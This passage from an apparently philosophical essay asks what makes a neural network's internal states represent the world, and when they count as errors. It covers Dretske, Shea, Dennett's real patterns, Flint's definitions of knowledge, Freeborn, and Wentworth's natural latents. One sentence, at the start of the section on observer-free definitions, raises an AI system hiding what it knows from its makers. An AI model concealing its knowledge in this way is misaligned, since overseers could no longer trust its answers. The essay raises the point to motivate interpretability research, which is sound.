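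Geiger and colleagues apply the same criteria to the circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, and then to networks that implement it. The small hand-built network meets the first two criteria, since $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal exactly when the last two objects match, and the answer depends on them. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the right answer is "alike". Raising $h_3$ from 0 to 1 by hand changes the output to 0.01, which means "not alike", and returning $h_3$ to 0 restores the right answer. The altered state seems to misrepresent the second pair, so the network meets the third criterion too.

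However, in the third test we called the altered state incorrect because we had already decided that $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand for whether the last two objects match, and that the network's task is to compare the pairs. Harding acknowledges that the theorist stipulates the task and a measure of which outputs are better, and that a state misrepresents something only relative to that task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has close counterparts of the first two criteria but calls the third redundant for its purposes. That claim is easier to accept for beliefs, whose contents are already true or false, than for a pair of activations with no agreed meaning.

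### Theories of what fixes the content

Dretske wanted to explain how a state can have meaning without anyone supplying it. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a mapmaker mistakenly prints it over dry land. Nobody assigns such a role to a brain state, but Dretske argues that the state can acquire one through learning. An adult teaches a child what a bird is by showing her birds and other things and correcting her answers. This produces some structure in the child's head that responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry different information, and she has a false belief.

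On this theory, the information that a structure developed to carry determines its content. Stich describes a later version in which a state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes its function. To have content on this account, an activation vector would have to belong to a type that indicated the target during training, and training would have to have connected that type to the output because it indicated the target.

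The first requirement is very hard to satisfy literally, because few activations in a trained network make anything certain. Dretske addresses this by holding some background conditions fixed, as engineers do when they call an instrument reliable without considering that its spring might break. For a network, this might mean deciding which inputs count as normal. Dretske acknowledges an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in choosing what to hold fixed, so the observer still has something to decide, even in a theory that treats information as objective.

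The appeal to function also addresses the disjunction problem. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates it with a frog whose neural state usually responds to flies but occasionally to bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee", and it would never be wrong. If its function is to detect flies, then it represents flies, and responding to a bee is an error.

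The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives function a larger role. He holds that representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to carry out some task. The relation may be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, in which internal states are related to one another in the same way as things outside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that the tasks come from stabilizing processes: natural selection, a system's contribution to its own survival, and learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit has persisted because many of those things were nutritious flies. A frog therefore fails at its task when it catches a black pellet.

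Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example of structural correspondence. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighboring places tend to excite each other. In some models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path while the rat stands still. If so, the connections represent which places are close together, because the rat's success depends on how well they match the layout of its surroundings.

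Williams stresses that structural match alone means almost nothing, since such matches are everywhere. If neurons differ in color, the differences could mirror the relations among some set of objects, but no process in the brain responds to the color of neurons. Distances between states in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but even if the brain responds to the distances between its states, the asteroids have nothing to do with the frog's success at catching flies. For an activation vector to represent something through structural match, later layers must respond to its relations with other vectors, and the network must do better at its task the more closely those relations match the target's.

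Yetman rejects the tie between representation and success. A traveler who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way around will reliably get lost, but still has a map. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, this use enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Behavior is robust if small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt it, whether it succeeds or fails. None of the four conditions concerns error, so if a state that meets them has an unusual value on some occasion, calling that value false requires a further reason.

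Role-based theories explain a state's content by its connections to other states rather than to the world. Millière and Buckner describe the reasoning for applying these theories to language models: "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, so its meaning may come from its place among concepts such as energy and friction. On this view, an activation vector has a certain content if it has the right causes and effects within the network. Geiger and colleagues suggest something similar for the pairs task. If the inputs already stand for facial expressions and the output already stands for a judgment, then whatever has the role of $B_2$ in the circuit means that the two faces have the same expression.

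That assumption about inputs and outputs is a large one. Harding notes that a theorist who wants to connect roles inside a network to things in the world must either add a separate account of reference or count roles that extend beyond the network. Millière and Buckner mention that if every connection contributes to meaning, changing one part of the network threatens to change the meaning of everything else. Role-based theories also have particular trouble explaining error. When a state malfunctions, that is still part of what the state does, so it is unclear why it should not be part of the role that fixes the state's content.

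### One error and two algorithms

Geiger and colleagues raise this problem using a network that almost implements the circuit for the pairs task but gets something wrong. We can make such a network from the hand-built one by setting the weights leading into $h_4$ to zero, so that $h_4$ is always 0, and changing nothing else. The network then treats the last two objects as a match unless the first of the two is 1 and the second is 0.

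| Last two objects | $(h_3, h_4)$ | How later layers treat them | $[A_3 = A_4]$ | $[A_3 \le A_4]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Match | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No match | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Match | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the wrong answer on 4 of its 16 possible inputs, those that end in (0, 1). Strictly speaking, it implements an amended circuit rather than the original one. The amended circuit differs only in that $B_2$ is 1 when the third object is no greater than the fourth, and it predicts the network's output on every input and after every interchange intervention. Under this circuit, $h_3$ and $h_4$ correctly represent that 0 is no greater than 1, so none of the network's representations is ever false. The obvious explanation of the wrong answers, that $h_3$ and $h_4$ misrepresent the two objects as matching, assumes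 the original circuit.

The same argument can be made about any network that makes mistakes. Anyone who claims that a network misrepresents something needs a reason to prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well.

One reason might be simplicity, because simpler descriptions often predict better. Suppose a network compares pairs of numbers correctly except for one pair in a million. An algorithm that fits the network exactly must include the exception, while a simpler algorithm leaves it out and will probably do better on untested numbers. For the disabled neuron, though, "no greater than" is about as simple as "equal to", and it also predicts more. If the last two objects are 0 and 2, the network treats them as a match, as the amended circuit predicts.

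Geiger and colleagues also consider the case where a larger system treats certain answers as errors and tends to correct them. The original circuit then describes an ideal toward which the network moves. Suppose someone resumes training with the right answers as labels, and the four mistakes disappear. The original circuit would then have predicted the network's later behavior, although the amended circuit described its behavior better at the time. But if the new labels follow the amended rule, the network already gets every answer right, so there are no errors for training to correct. And if nobody trains the network again, there may be no correction at all.

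Past training has the advantage that later disuse cannot change it. If the training labels followed the original circuit, training penalized the network whenever it gave one of the four wrong answers. But if no training example ended in (0, 1), both rules gave the same labels, and the training record doesn't show which rule the network got right or wrong. Dretske's reply to a similar difficulty helps only partly. All water contains oxygen, but one can show that a child has learned to recognize water rather than oxygen by presenting rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and seeing that the child doesn't call them water. The same kind of test on this network would favor "no greater than", and the four answers would then no longer count as wrong.

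### The same weights with different histories

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses the example of a coin detector in a vending machine to show how history can matter to what an internal state stands for. The detector is used to accept American quarters, so it makes a mistake when it accepts a metal slug of the same size and weight. Panama once issued quarter-balboas struck from the same stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. If someone ships the detector to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

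The disabled network can be in the same position. Suppose one group trains a network on labels from the original circuit, stops before the network is perfect, and ends with the weights described above. Another group trains on labels from the amended circuit and happens to end with the same weights. If training determines what counts as an error, the first network misrepresents the pair (0, 1) and the second represents it correctly, even though every probe and intervention would give the same result on both.

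Suppose a third network gets its weights from a random number generator. The network has 36 weights, each equal to −1, −0.99, 0 or 1, so a generator that picks among these four values will produce this exact network about once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. (Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident, is a similar case.) The third network has no training history, so on a purely historical theory it has no representations and makes no errors. But on Harding's approach, once a theorist stipulates the pairs task, all three networks misrepresent (0, 1) equally, because they respond to the same corrections in the same way.

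Training therefore supplies a standard of error that does not depend on the person who later studies the network. That person can look up the labels and can be mistaken about them. But the standard is a fact about the network's past, so nobody can find it by examining the weights alone. It also depends on human choice, because the people who trained the network chose the labels, whereas natural selection gave the frog its standard without anyone choosing it.

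Dennett would say this is true of people as well as machines. He applies the same practical rules of interpretation to people as to the coin detector. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, that human thoughts have meaning in their own right while an artifact's states get their meaning from its users. He also thinks a device can acquire a function later. If the coin detector reaches Panama by accident and the owner of a vending business then adopts it because it detects quarter-balboas, detecting them becomes its function. By the same reasoning, the random network would acquire a standard of error when somebody chose it for comparing pairs, even though its weights had not changed.

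It is hard to see what such a change could explain about the network's behavior. The network gave the same answers to the same inputs, by the same arithmetic, before anybody adopted the change. History can explain why a trained network has its weights, but the weights and the input are enough to explain each output.

### Content as a gloss

This is close to the view of the philosopher Frances Egan, who regards content as a gloss that theorists add for their own purposes. On this view, the real explanation of the pairs network is the series of subtractions and sums it performs. Saying that $h_3$ and $h_4$ stand for a match helps us see why those calculations solve a problem about shapes or faces, but someone with other interests could describe them differently. In a reply to reviews of his 2018 book on representation, Shea addresses two of Egan's objections: that his account contains an unacknowledged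 pragmatic element, and that it leaves content with nothing to explain.

One answer, from Harding, is to treat a network's later layers as a decoder of the activations they receive. A single activation vector bears information only relative to some way of decoding it, and the later layers provide one. In the pairs network, for example, the next layer ignores the order of the objects in each pair, regardless of how an outside theorist might prefer to decode the activations. Treating later layers as a decoder also partly answers Mitchell's question about what could read a map inside a network.

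The reply works against the idea that a theorist may divide up the activations in any way, but it is weaker on what the activations mean. Harding acknowledges that the later layers contain no explicit interpretation, so researchers have to infer one from a set of plausible probes, and that how to choose those probes is still an open problem. More seriously, the later layers respond to the activations in the same way whether the inputs stand for shapes or faces. In the disabled network, they respond to (0, 0) in the same way after (0, 1) as after (1, 1), and nothing in that response makes one case correct and the other a mistake. The later layers can determine which differences affect what the network does, but the standard for error has to come from somewhere else.

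### Whether language models represent the world

These disagreements carry over to language models, where much of the dispute is about whether activations can stand for anything besides text. Yetman asks the more basic question of whether these models ever use representations or only look up memorized material. Yetman argues that look-up cannot explain some of their behavior and that representation is the only viable alternative, but takes no position on whether the models represent the world or only features of text. This argument works only if there are no other options, and a large collection of narrow rules, like the one Mitchell suspects in OthelloGPT, may not clearly count as either look-up or representation.

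In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) collect five conditions from the main theories of representation: internal states must carry information about the world, cause behavior, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five and conclude that these models have robust internal representations. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

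Their strategy has the advantage that it doesn't depend on any one theory. But even if a state meets each condition in some way, that does not settle what the state represents. For example, training is a process of selection, but training a model to predict text may select only for representing text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for that limit in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable, and an octopus taps the line. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, so it has no way to connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

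Other sceptics object to the comparison with minds itself. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argued in 2024 that such claims treat language models as agents when they are only models, and that an ability to predict does not amount to causal understanding. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that the models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, and not the world directly.

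Millière and Buckner argue that it is a fallacy to infer that a model can only predict tokens just because it was trained to do so. This is a good reply to claims about what a model can do. It is less effective under a historical theory of content, because the training objective then helps determine what counts as an error.

Williams applies such a theory to an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to state the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, since most people still write "Warsaw". Williams argues that the first stage of training supports treating prediction as the task, because it rewards only predicting the next token. Later training on human ratings can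 support treating the task as stating the capital, because raters reject some answers for being false, and the falsehood helps cause the change in the model's weights.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the raters have not heard about Kraków either, they will reward "Warsaw". Training on their ratings therefore favors what the raters believe, which is usually true, even when their beliefs and the truth differ. A defender can reply that the raters were trying to reward true answers, but this reply relies on the intentions of people outside the network.

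Even a model whose only task is prediction could represent the world as a means to that end. Williams suggests that a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might first find the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. To find out, researchers can change the activations to match the real geography more closely, then change them to match the word statistics more closely, and see which helps more. Geography and word statistics differ enough for this test to work, since "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

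Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some language models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" often also shifted the output from other countries toward their capitals, although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. This suggests that later layers respond to relations between activation vectors, but it does not show whether those relations are useful because they reflect geography or because they reflect patterns in text.

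In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country where each city lies. Pushing the activations toward the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that neither model had been trained on human ratings, so on the historical theory Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. They also made no comparable change to bring the activations into line with word statistics, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were using the activations' correspondence with coordinates or with word statistics.

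## Attempts to define it without an observer

Every test so far has relied on somebody's decision about what to look for, how to look for it or what counts as an error. A few researchers have tried to avoid such decisions by finding something in a system or its surroundings that would be there no matter who examined it. Part of their motive is practical, because if an AI system were hiding what it knows, its answers would not reveal it, and its makers' intentions might not either.

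Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, starts from a closed physical system, such as a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one corner. Flint wants a way to test this claim using only the physical state, without assuming which parts are agents, computers or beliefs. Flint has in mind cases like a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly learned a good deal about human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off, but would worry less if it had merely recorded some video.

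### Four definitions of accumulating knowledge

A map that looks like its territory is the obvious sign of knowledge, but a definition based on resemblance would miss knowledge stored in other forms. As a ship's crew charts a coast on paper, the lines increasingly match the shoreline. A computer can store the same chart as a file, but the electrons in its memory don't form anything that looks like a coastline.

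Mutual information does not depend on appearance. One could run the container many times with an object in different places and measure how much the computer's physical state reveals about the object's location. But the light that reaches the computer's camera also strikes its case, where it disturbs electrons and leaves tiny marks. The case may hold as much information about the object as the computer does, but Flint does not think the case knows anything.

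Some readers defended mutual information anyway. One was happy to credit a rock with knowledge of human affairs, as long as we mean the rock examined atom by atom and not the rock as an everyday object. Another reader's point about noise does more damage to the hope of avoiding an observer. Let $a$ be 0 or 1 depending on whether the object is on the left or the right, and let $b$ be 0 or 1 depending on how an atom in the case happens to be moving. Suppose the light leaves a mark $c$ that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each value is equally likely, then

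$$I(a; c) = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad I(a; c \mid b) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The mark reveals the object's exact position if the atom moves the same way in every run, but reveals nothing about the object if the atom's motion varies from run to run. A single run could belong to either set, so someone has to choose which runs to compare it with before we can say whether the case has the information.

Another suggestion was to treat mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and build up from there. For instance, information would count as accessible if it helped the system reach some goal. Flint pointed out that we would then need to define a goal in physical terms.

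Flint's next definition counts only information held in a digital layer. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but these fall into two groups, "high" and "low". Knowing the group for every cell is enough to predict the groups at the next step, and few ways of grouping physical states have this property. The definition equates knowledge with the mutual information between the digital state of a region and the detailed physical state of the whole system. The marks on the case no longer count, because they aren't part of a digital layer.

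The counterexample is a computer that does nothing but record video. It scores at least as high as one that uses the video to build a model and then deletes the recording, because processing data can't add information about what the camera saw. Usable information could favor the model, but only after someone had fixed a class of decoders. A reader also noticed a problem with the formula. The digital state $d$ is part of the state $s$ of the whole system, so $s$ leaves no uncertainty about $d$, and

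$$I(d; s) = H(d) - H(d \mid s) = H(d)$$

A computer that filled its memory with random digits would therefore get the highest possible score.

The remaining definition looks at action. Imagine a go-kart that uses a camera to judge the shape of the next turn and plans its steering, and another that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course. Just as each kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The kart that plans does worse than if it had approached a left turn normally, because it has already committed itself to going right. The kart that bumps into walls does no worse. In symbols, let $V(e)$ be a kart's performance when it starts out in environment $e$, and $V(e_0 \to e)$ its performance when someone moves it from $e_0$ to $e$ partway through. Its knowledge of $e_0$ is then

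$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[V(e) - V(e_0 \to e)\right]$$

averaged over environments similar to $e_0$. A kart that bumps into walls while recording everything its sensors detect still scores zero, so this definition deals with the video recorder.

Flint rejects this definition using the example of a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate chart but before anyone has used it. No action ever depends on the chart, but it would be odd to say that there was no knowledge on board. The definition can also give a high score for the wrong reason. If the right turn is muddy, a kart that leaves it with slippery tires will do badly on the left turn, regardless of any knowledge it has gained. Someone also has to decide what counts as good performance and which environments are similar enough to include.

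In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner argued that we call the chart knowledge because we expect that somebody could read it. If so, examining the chart's atoms is not enough, and we also have to look at its surroundings to see who might read it. Wentworth suggested treating a lack of information as a limit on choice. A medieval smith would like to work iron differently depending on its composition, but has to treat kinds he can't tell apart the same way. A note that says which kind he has removes the limit. This account covers the sunken chart, since a sailor who had it could have steered differently on different coasts. It also makes the chart's knowledge relative to a reader and the actions open to that reader.

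Flint was not satisfied with any of the four definitions, and concluded only that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

### Real patterns

Perhaps we can say that structure is present without mentioning a reader. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrates this with images of black and white bars, to which a program has added different amounts of noise.

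Suppose an image has 900 dots, so listing them all takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the bars, which might take 50 bits, and then say which dots are exceptions. If the program flips each dot with probability $q$, the exceptions take about

$$900\left[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

bits with the best possible code.

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the bars |
|---|---|---|
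| 1% | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

The bars are a real pattern as long as the total is below 900. At 50 percent noise, mentioning them only makes the description longer. An article on the website Geometry Matters gives a similar demonstration with a checkerboard image. The 65-kilobyte image compresses to 1 kilobyte when clean, to 30 kilobytes with moderate noise, and not at all when noise dominates.

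According to the same article, a pattern on Dennett's view is real if an efficient description exists, "whether or not anybody can devise it". That is about as observer-free as a definition gets. The length of a description does depend on the language in which we write it, but a standard result limits how much this matters. If $K_A(x)$ and $K_B(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of $x$ in two programming languages, then

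$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that translates between them and does not depend on $x$. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, a pattern that saves a million bits is real in both languages. The bars at 33 percent noise save only 27 bits, so they could be real in one language and not in the other.

Dennett's test ignores whether anybody can find the description. We can prove that a pattern exists by writing down a description shorter than the full list, but we usually can't prove that no pattern exists, because no general procedure finds the shortest description. The same data can also contain many real patterns. In the image with 10 percent noise, most dots match the dot to their left, and a description based on this fact alone is also shorter than the full list, though longer than the one based on the bars. Dennett's test therefore doesn't identify which pattern a network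 has picked up.

Physical systems raise a further difficulty, because they have to be turned into data before the test can be applied. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse proposes judging how hard it is to interpret the system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of neuroimaging, where scientists have to interpret their data to map brain activity.

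This criterion would exclude the labels that turn a warming rock into a computer and the mappings that hide a table of answers, since both need a separate entry for every state. Linear decoders are much shorter, though still not very short. A linear probe that reads all 64 squares of an Othello board from 512 activations, with three possible labels for each square, has about 98,000 weights, or about 1.6 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A table of every board in the 20 million training games would take more than 100 billion bits. The criterion therefore gives a reason to prefer linear decoders that doesn't depend on anyone's habits, but shortness is a matter of degree, and someone still has to choose the cutoff.

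### Understanding as compression

Freeborn uses Dennett's test to define understanding. A system understands a property of some part of the world if it contains an adequate model of that part, the model tracks the property without memorizing it, the model is stably connected to the world, and the system can use the model to work out the property. Understanding comes in degrees. For example, Tycho Brahe could fill in the gaps in his tables of Mars's past positions, Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

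The requirement not to memorize is where compression comes in. Let $D$ be the training data and $H$ a hypothesis about them, and let $L$ measure length in bits. $H$ captures a real pattern only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add modulo 113, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a complete table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The instruction to add the numbers and keep the remainder takes perhaps a few hundred bits and leaves no exceptions to list, so by this measure the rule is an excellent hypothesis.

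But a network does not store the rule as an instruction. A network with 200,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 6.4 million bits to write down, over 70 times as many as the table. Taken literally, the inequality would mean that the network has compressed nothing, even if it adds perfectly. Freeborn instead considers the network's effective length, measured with "a suitable model class", and asks whether it grows in step with the number of training examples, as a table's would. This is a sensible repair, but it again requires choosing an admissible class.

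Compression is not sufficient either. A network that classifies objects by the backgrounds they usually appear against has also compressed its training data. Freeborn therefore requires predictions to stay the same when features change that are irrelevant to the property. If $\hat{p}(\omega)$ is the system's prediction in situation $\omega$ and $\pi$ is such a change,

$$\hat{p}(\omega) \approx \hat{p}(\pi(\omega))$$

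Freeborn accepts that it is "necessarily interest-relative" which changes preserve the relevant structure. For example, a change in lighting is irrelevant if the network must name the object in a photograph, but not if it must estimate the time of day.

Requiring the system itself to work out the property reduces the observer's role. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards may be evidence of information in the activations, but on Freeborn's account it isn't part of the system's competence, because the system never runs it. Only the fixed routine that turns situations into outputs in normal operation counts, including the steps that prepare the inputs and interpret the outputs. The people who deployed the system chose those steps, and someone who studies it later can't substitute others.

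### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many different kinds of minds will end up using them. If so, what is worth internalizing would depend on the world rather than on an observer's choice.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two parts of a system. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the parts are independent of each other once we know $\Lambda$:

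$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either part is enough to recover $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. If the gas is in equilibrium, we can estimate its temperature accurately from any sizable portion, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in a distant one.

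A coin of unknown bias shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two flips then match two thirds of the time, since each flip gives evidence about the bias and so about the other flip. Once we know the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation. But it fails redundancy badly, because a single flip gives little information about the bias.

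Now let each part be a batch of 1,000 flips. One batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The table gives approximate results for three ways of summarizing the coin.

| Summary | Uncertainty after seeing one batch | Information the batches still share, given the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the coin favors heads or tails | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
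| Which tenth of the range contains the bias | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| The exact bias | Infinite | 0 |

We can easily recover a coarse summary from either batch of flips, but it leaves much of what the batches share unexplained. The exact bias explains all of it, but no number of flips can determine every digit. However we round the bias, these two errors add up to roughly a bit or more. With longer batches, this total becomes a smaller fraction of the information the batches share, but it does not disappear. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent, and we also have to decide how good an approximation we need.

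### What the translation theorems prove

The central theorem concerns two latents that may come from different models. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy for the same observations, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So $\Lambda'$ can have only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

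Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. If mediation is off by $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then with two observations

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. The two batches nearly always agree on the more common side, and knowing one result leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

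For translation, suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If it is natural, the guarantee follows from the central theorem. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because $X_2$ gives no further information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. He could also use $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

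The theorem shows when two ways of describing the world must have something in common, but it is weaker as an account of internalization than it may sound. The Bob who uses $X_1$ has only stored his raw observations. Alice's latent is a function of those observations, just as a bird's species is a function of the pixels in a photograph. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function can be, so by this standard Flint's video recorder contains every natural latent of whatever it films.

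Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for looking for natural latents inside trained networks. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another with limited storage will tend to keep just that summary. It is also the largest summary that satisfies redundancy, which should make it useful to a system that can't rely on any single observation. The theorems do not show that trained networks contain natural latents.

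The theorems do not show that a natural latent always exists. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity on which they always agree, and this depends on how we divide the system. For example, three single flips of a coin with unknown bias have no natural latent, but two long batches of flips have an approximate one. Similarly, one atom isn't enough to tell whether an animal is a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition if the parts are atoms. It does better if the parts are large pieces of the animal. The theorems assume that both agents agree on the parts.

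### Different senses and different goals

Even if the world contains natural summaries, different minds may need different ones. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions mostly because the minds themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, however long it explores a colorful world.

The essay's best example is a game played on a six-by-six grid of randomly arranged black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. If both players have to use short programs, the first will probably develop a category for the top half and the second a category for the edge. A player with unlimited memory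 might need no categories, since it could store a separate instruction for every pixel. All the players see the same board, so the differences in their categories must come from how they score or how much they can store.

The example is even more of a problem for natural latents. The pixels are independent, so no region of the starting board carries information about any other, and a natural latent has nothing to summarize. Yet both players develop useful abstractions that the theory does not predict.

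Wentworth replied that the hypothesis requires the minds to share an environment, but not goals, constraints or senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. If minds with different goals failed to converge, Wentworth would count that as evidence against the hypothesis, provided that their goals rewarded general-purpose abilities and the minds had acquired those abilities. The game does not reward such abilities. A weaker or more specialized mind will use only some of the natural abstractions, but it will still draw from the same set of distinct abstractions, not from a continuous range of possibilities. A mind could also do without them, for example by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

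Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other, and so would have reason to learn the other's categories as well as its own. This works only because one player's goals have become part of the other's environment.

A related objection is that pressure is useful to us because we deal with large amounts of gas at once, and it wouldn't help someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. Wentworth answers that we can't freely choose what to track. Collisions between molecules magnify tiny differences so quickly that, without extraordinarily precise measurements, nobody can predict where the molecule will be much later any better than the pressure, volume and temperature allow. These therefore remain the right summary for an observer with ordinary instruments, whatever that observer cares about.

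That is a good answer about goals, but it still depends on the observer's senses, specifically on how precisely they can measure. Wentworth accepts this, and expects the dependence to shrink as minds become more capable. A mind that often discovers late what it needs, like a player who learns a game's winning conditions only halfway through, has reason to learn about many things in advance. It can also build instruments, such as thermal cameras, to detect what its senses miss. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because when two systems fail to converge, a defender can always say that one was not general or capable enough.

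### Convergence between networks

Wentworth and Lorell think that a lot of convergence has already happened. One sign of it is that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images and

$$2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$$

ways to sort them into pictures of dogs and everything else. Five labeled pictures reduce that number only by a factor of 32. Children must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word, and they must have done it in much the same way as the adults who use it. But children and adults also have similar brains and senses, so their agreement does not show that the world did the narrowing.

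For networks, Wentworth and Lorell point to the success of model merging, which combines the weights of several networks into one. The article they cite is about combining language models after further training. If the models started out as copies of the same network, it is not surprising that their weights can still be combined.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence is that larger networks agree more with each other about which items are similar, even when some learned from images and others from text. This is a fairly weak kind of agreement, because rotating all of a network's activation vectors together preserves the distances between them but changes what every neuron responds to.

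The most common objection is that the networks share human data. People decide what to photograph and what to write about, and their captions put the world into human categories. Two networks trained on such data could converge on the way people see the world, even if nothing in the world itself favored that view. The translation theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, and it applies whether nature or human culture produced the data.

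Later experiments on small, well-defined worlds help to separate the two explanations. The Othello models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned are of little use here because they all trained on the same games. The taxi networks are more informative because they trained on different computer-generated routes through the same city. The large network trained on random walks encoded the legal moves far better than the one trained on shortest paths, so what the networks internalized depended on the task even though the streets were the same.

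Wentworth could fairly reply that a network that only has to find shortest paths is a specialized system, and that such systems need not converge. The most general networks we have are language models, but they have also been trained on the most human writing, so they could have picked up human abstractions from it. A better test would check whether general-purpose systems trained on something else, such as raw sensor readings, develop the abstractions that people use.

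### Explanations inside the network

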